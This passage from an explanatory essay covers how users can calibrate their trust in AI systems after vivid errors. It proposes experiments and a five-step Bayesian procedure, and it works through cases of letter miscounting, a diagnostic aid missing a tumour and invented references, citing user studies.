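Researchers could also show participants a second error right after the first. Suppose two users raise their expected error rate from 0.35% to 3.65% after one error, one using the mixture and the other a weak counting prior. A second error should raise the mixture user's estimate by only another 1.3 points, because she already suspected a flaw and no program in her mixture errs more than 5% of the time, while the other user's estimate should rise by 3.1 points. A long run of correct answers would also distinguish the two users, since trust recovers much sooner under the mixture. Records of real use, such as those of the insulin patients, can't provide this comparison unless someone also asks the users what they believe.

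Experimenters could also remove the ambiguity by telling participants what share of programs are flawed and how often each type errs, as card experiments do, so that there is only one correct answer. This would also test whether people can use a mixture properly, which is doubtful. *Weighting Models* reports that people often weigh competing models of the same data in a biased way, and frequently become more certain whatever the data are.

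None of these designs isolates the effect of vividness. That would require two equally informative errors, one more memorable than the other. Researchers could tell all participants that sound and flawed programs make both errors at the same known rates, then show half of them a dull misprint and the other half an absurd blunder. An ideal observer would react identically to both, under the counting model, the mixture or any other model. If participants' trust fell further after the blunder, the difference would measure how much people overweight an error because it is vivid.

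## What a calibrated reaction to a vivid error looks like

A user whose assistant has just made an absurd mistake can't wait for those experiments, but she can do a rough version of the ideal observer's calculation in five steps:

1. Write down the record before the error. She lists how many answers she has checked on each kind of task and how many were wrong. Unchecked answers count for little.
2. Estimate how often a good system would make this mistake and how often a bad one would. She multiplies the ratio by the odds she would have given, before the error, that her system is bad.
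3. Decide which other tasks share the cause of the error, and lower her estimate most for those.
4. Set her reliance on each task by the stakes. She accepts unchecked output only where the odds of a right answer exceed the loss from a wrong one divided by the gain from a right one.
5. Keep testing the system where mistakes are cheap and easy to spot.

The user starts with the assistant's record because the error will soon be easier to recall than the successes. The second step, estimating how often good systems fail, is the hardest because users seldom know this. She can get a rough idea by putting the same question to a few other well-regarded assistants. If most of them fail too, the error is weak evidence against her assistant in particular.

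Few other models got the car wash question right every time, so the wrong answer gives her little reason to trust this assistant less than the others. She has learned that assistants can overlook an unstated condition, so she should check advice that depends on one, but she can keep using the assistant for her letters as before.

The last step guards against the hot stove effect. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* points out that avoiding a system can become self-fulfilling through biased sampling. Ten tests are enough to expose a serious weakness, because an assistant that fails 3 times in 10 has less than a 3% chance of passing them all. But they can't show that an assistant is excellent, since one that fails 1 time in 20 still has about a 60% chance of passing them all.

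### How far distrust should spread

An error on one kind of task is also evidence about other kinds. Its strength depends on r, the correlation between reliability on the two kinds of task across the systems the user might have. If she was equally unsure about both beforehand, then approximately:

> change in log-odds on the other task = r × change in log-odds on the failed task

The rule assumes that the log-odds of a right answer on the two tasks are normally distributed. When the estimate for one task changes by one unit, the best estimate for the other changes by their covariance divided by the variance of the first. If the variances are equal, that ratio is the correlation r.

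Suppose a user thinks an assistant is right 95% of the time on each of two tasks, and errors on one lower her estimate for that task to 70%. Her odds of a right answer on that task fall from 19 to 2.3, a factor of about 8.1. Her odds on the other task should fall by a factor of 8.1 to the power r, where r is the share of the change in log-odds that carries over. That factor is 1.5 if r is 0.2 and 5.4 if r is 0.8.

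| Correlation | Other task, equally uncertain | Other task, with a long record of its own |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 95% → 92.6% | 95% → 94.8% |
| 0.8 | 95% → 78.0% | 95% → 92.7% |

The last column assumes she has checked enough work on the other task to cut the variance of her estimate to a tenth. This direct evidence prevents most of the carry-over, even between closely related tasks. If r is 0, nothing should carry over, which is the benchmark Biswas and colleagues used.

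*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (Soh, Xie and colleagues, 2018) builds a fuller model on the same principle. The model places similar tasks close together in a space, and the correlation between two tasks shrinks as the distance between them grows. Under its formula, a correlation of 0.8 falls to 0.2 when the distance becomes 2.7 times as large.

In one study, 32 people watched a household robot and a simulated self-driving car each either succeed twice or fail twice. Their trust changed most for tasks in the same category, such as picking up another object, and a little for tasks in a different category. People therefore seem to carry trust over more between similar tasks, as they should, although a study this small can't show whether they carry over the right amount.

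People may also compare tasks by how they look when they should compare them by what causes the errors, and so miss that an errand and a spreadsheet can both contain an unstated condition.

### A chatbot that miscounts letters

Suppose a user who doesn't know that chatbots often miscount letters asks one how many times a letter occurs in a word, and it gets the answer wrong. Beforehand, she thought there was a 90% chance that it counted letters correctly 99% of the time, and a 10% chance that it did so only half the time. An accuracy of 50% is realistic for models of 2025. In *CharBench* (2025), a test of counting and locating characters, models averaged 50.3%.

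A bad counter is 50 times as likely as a good one to make the mistake, so the chance that her chatbot is a bad counter rises from 10% to 85%. Her estimate of its accuracy at counting letters falls from 94% to 57%. If she also uses it to summarise reports, and r is 0.2, her estimate of its accuracy at summaries falls only from 95% to 92%.

A low correlation is a reasonable assumption here because models that do very well on demanding language tasks have done badly at counting letters. A miscount therefore does little to distinguish strong models from weak ones. If she had already known this and put the chance that the chatbot was a bad counter at 90%, the miscount would lower her estimate for summaries only from 95% to 94.8%.

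She still has to decide which tasks belong with letter counting. It makes more sense for her to distrust the chatbot with counting than with all text that looks odd or splits into many chunks. Tokenization may be part of the cause, since GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as the chunks "str", "raw" and "berry", according to *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025). But when *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (2026) tested models on counting the items in a list, every model did better on random strings than on the comparison items, although the strings took about four times as many chunks.

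She should test the chatbot on words she picks herself. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that leading models in November 2025 correctly answered the well-known question about the letter r in "strawberry" but could still get small variations wrong, such as a misspelling with an extra r. These examples came from a few deliberate attempts to trip the models up, so they don't give an error rate. She loses little by distrusting the chatbot on letter counts, because she can count the letters herself in seconds.

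### A diagnostic aid that misses an obvious tumour

A missed cancer is often weak evidence against a diagnostic aid, because good aids and good doctors miss many. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study with 39 months of follow-up, Google's system detected 54.1% of cancers and the first human reader detected 43.7%. Missing an obvious tumour is stronger evidence, because a working aid should almost never do that.

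Suppose a working aid misses 1 obvious tumour in 500, and an aid receiving faulty images misses 1 in 5. The likelihood ratio is then 100, so if the clinic thought there was a 1% chance of such a fault, one miss raises it to about 50%.

A long record gives little assurance after an error, because the fault may be new. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that began recalling about four times as many women after an upgrade to the image-processing software. The change in the images was hardly visible, and adjusting the AI's threshold brought recalls back to normal. A change in the images could presumably also make an AI flag too few cases. Google's system also needed a new threshold when it ran on live cases at 12 sites.

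The clinic should therefore suspend the aid while it checks. Suppose 4 women in every 1,000 have an obvious tumour. If the clinic kept using the aid, a 50% chance of a fault would mean about 0.4 extra missed tumours per 1,000 women, unless a radiologist caught them. Suspending the aid requires some extra radiolog
time until the check is done.

The check can be short. If the aid finds the tumour in each of 20 images where it is obvious, the chance of a fault falls from 50% to about 1%. But the images must have gone through the current software. Images archived before an upgrade would bypass the step that may be faulty, so the aid would pass even if it had the fault.

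An error should lower trust in every image that takes the same route, where r is close to 1, and should lower it much less for images from clinics with other equipment. Mackenzie and colleagues collected the settings of 498 British mammography machines and found between two and seven versions of the workstation software in use for each model. A clinic that finds a fault should first warn other clinics using the same version.

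### An assistant that invents a source

Users in *Who's Sorry Now* (2025) were less willing to reuse an AI after it had made something up than after an ordinary factual error. Many responded by changing how they would rely on it, which is the better reaction if they do so for the right uses.

Suppose an assistant includes an article that does not exist in a list of references. The user had thought there was an 80% chance that it was careful, inventing 1 reference in 100, and a 20% chance that it was careless, inventing 30 in 100. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references and found that between 11.4% and 56.8% were invented, so the second figure is not extreme. (The true rates are probably somewhat lower, because 8 of 75 references that Naser's method had classed as invented turned out to be real.)

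After the error, the chance that the assistant is careless is 88%, and the expected share of invented references rises from 6.8% to 26.6%. She should now expect about five invented references in a list of 20. She should check all 20, but she should have been doing that already, since her earlier beliefs implied one or two invented references per list.

The carry-over rule gives different results for her other uses of the assistant. Recalling dates and quotations probably shares the cause of the error, so r might be 0.8, and an estimate of 95% for those tasks should fall to 84%. Editing text that she supplies requires much less recall. If r is 0.2 for editing, her estimate falls only to 93%. She can keep using the assistant as an editor while checking any fact it adds.

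Repeating a request or asking several models helps her decide which references to check first. Naser found that 88.9% of references were real if they appeared in at least two runs of the same request, and 95.6% if at least three models cited them. About 1 in 23 references that pass the stricter test are still invented, so she has to look up any that matter. She can't rely on web search to solve the problem either, because *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that searching online did not consistently reduce invalid references.

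### Whether displaying a track record helps

Developers and employers could supply some of the numbers the procedure needs. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes a study in which an AI's stated and observed overall accuracy affected trust more than the confidence score for each prediction.

But a better-informed user does not always act differently. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues (2024) had people run a simulated bread shop and decide how many loaves to order each day. For 30 rounds, they could keep their own order or switch to an AI's. They would have earned about 10% more on average by always following the AI.

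Participants who saw the AI's cumulative profit beside their own ended with more trust in it than those who saw only its recommendations (4.84 against 4.09 on a seven-point scale). But they followed it in 48.2% of rounds, compared with 45.2%, a difference small enough to be chance. They were also recruited four months after the other groups, so differences between the samples may explain part of their higher trust.

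Accuracy by type of task is closer to what the procedure requires. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, had 225 people classify 30 items each in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and others had a simulated AI that was right on 95% of ordinary items but only 20% or 40% of two difficult kinds. One group with the AI also saw a note on each difficult item giving the AI's accuracy for that kind.

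People who had the AI and the notes did better than people without an AI on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people working alone were already about 90% accurate. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between people who had the AI with notes and those who had it without, so the evidence for the notes themselves is weaker. The notes helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answer often accepted its mistakes, while those who saw the note overruled it. With fake reviews, a warning that the AI was probably wrong did not help people on the difficult items, perhaps because they couldn't spot a fake review themselves. The notes had no significant effect on stated trust.

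Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, found that practice can help people use an AI better than accuracy figures alone do. Participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photographs, and all of them saw a card listing the AI's accuracy by category, such as 62% for images with one to four lights and 90% for those with more than five. People who had only the card and the AI's help were right 77.2% of the time, slightly less often than the AI alone. Others also took short lessons in which they worked through examples, learned whether they and the AI were right, and read a description of where to rely on it. They were right 82.6% of the time.

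The same kind of lesson had no effect on multiple-choice questions, where the AI was right 72.9% of the time and unaided people 52.8%. If an AI is better than its user on almost every task, knowing its weak spots changes few of the user's decisions. Lessons and notes seem most useful when the user can do better than the AI on the tasks it gets wrong.

More detail can also be unhelpful. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) cites a study in which people valued an algorithm less when its performance was shown as a series of numbers instead of an average, which the researchers attributed to mental effort. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an AI's predictions raised people's accuracy on one task from 24.6% to between 53.5% and 60.5%, but adding explanations, heatmaps or probabilities made no significant difference.

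An assistant could instead adapt its behaviour to the user's current trust. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), an assistant that did this reduced under-reliance when trust was low and over-reliance when it was high. The assistant received the user's trust rating after each interaction, which an ordinary assistant would have to guess.

### Unseen errors and changing versions

The procedure starts from a record of past performance that usually makes the AI look more accurate than it is. In the interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), most users said they could generally tell when ChatGPT was wrong, especially on subjects they knew. They are more likely to miss its mistakes on unfamiliar subjects, where they most need its help.

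Experts miss invented references too. *Where Fake Citations Are Made* (2026) reports that an audit found more than 100 of them in papers that had passed peer review at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that four large collections of scientific papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, if the trends up to August continued. Many papers contained a few each, which makes the references harder to notice than if they were concentrated in a few papers.

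A user can roughly correct for the errors she missed by dividing the number she noticed by the share she expects to notice. If she saw 2 mistakes in 200 answers but catches only a quarter of all mistakes, the true number is about 8, and the assistant's accuracy is about 96%, not 99%. To estimate that share, she can pick some old answers at random, check them thoroughly, and see how many mistakes she had missed.

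Gaining more experience with a model does not replace checking its work. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) found that people who talked to a model without a display of its internal activity became more confident in their judgments of its behaviour but no better at judging it. Other users' ratings may not help much either, since *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) found that people's evaluations of language models reflected their expectations more than the models' performance.

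Even an accurate record of a model's performance goes out of date when the model is updated. Naser found that the rate of invented references fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with the later GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5. After an update, a user should give her old record less weight and repeat her quick tests, whether the last version impressed or disappointed her.

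A user may not feel the need to adjust her trust when an AI system is updated. In *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, people received immediate feedback on how well they did with an automated aid, but their trust did not follow changes in its reliability. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave one group an aid that improved from 50% to 100% reliable and another group one that declined from 100% to 50%. Trust did not differ between the groups, but how much people depended on the aid did follow its reliability. To tell whether she has adjusted to a new version, a user should therefore look at how often she accepts its answers as well as how much she says she trusts it.
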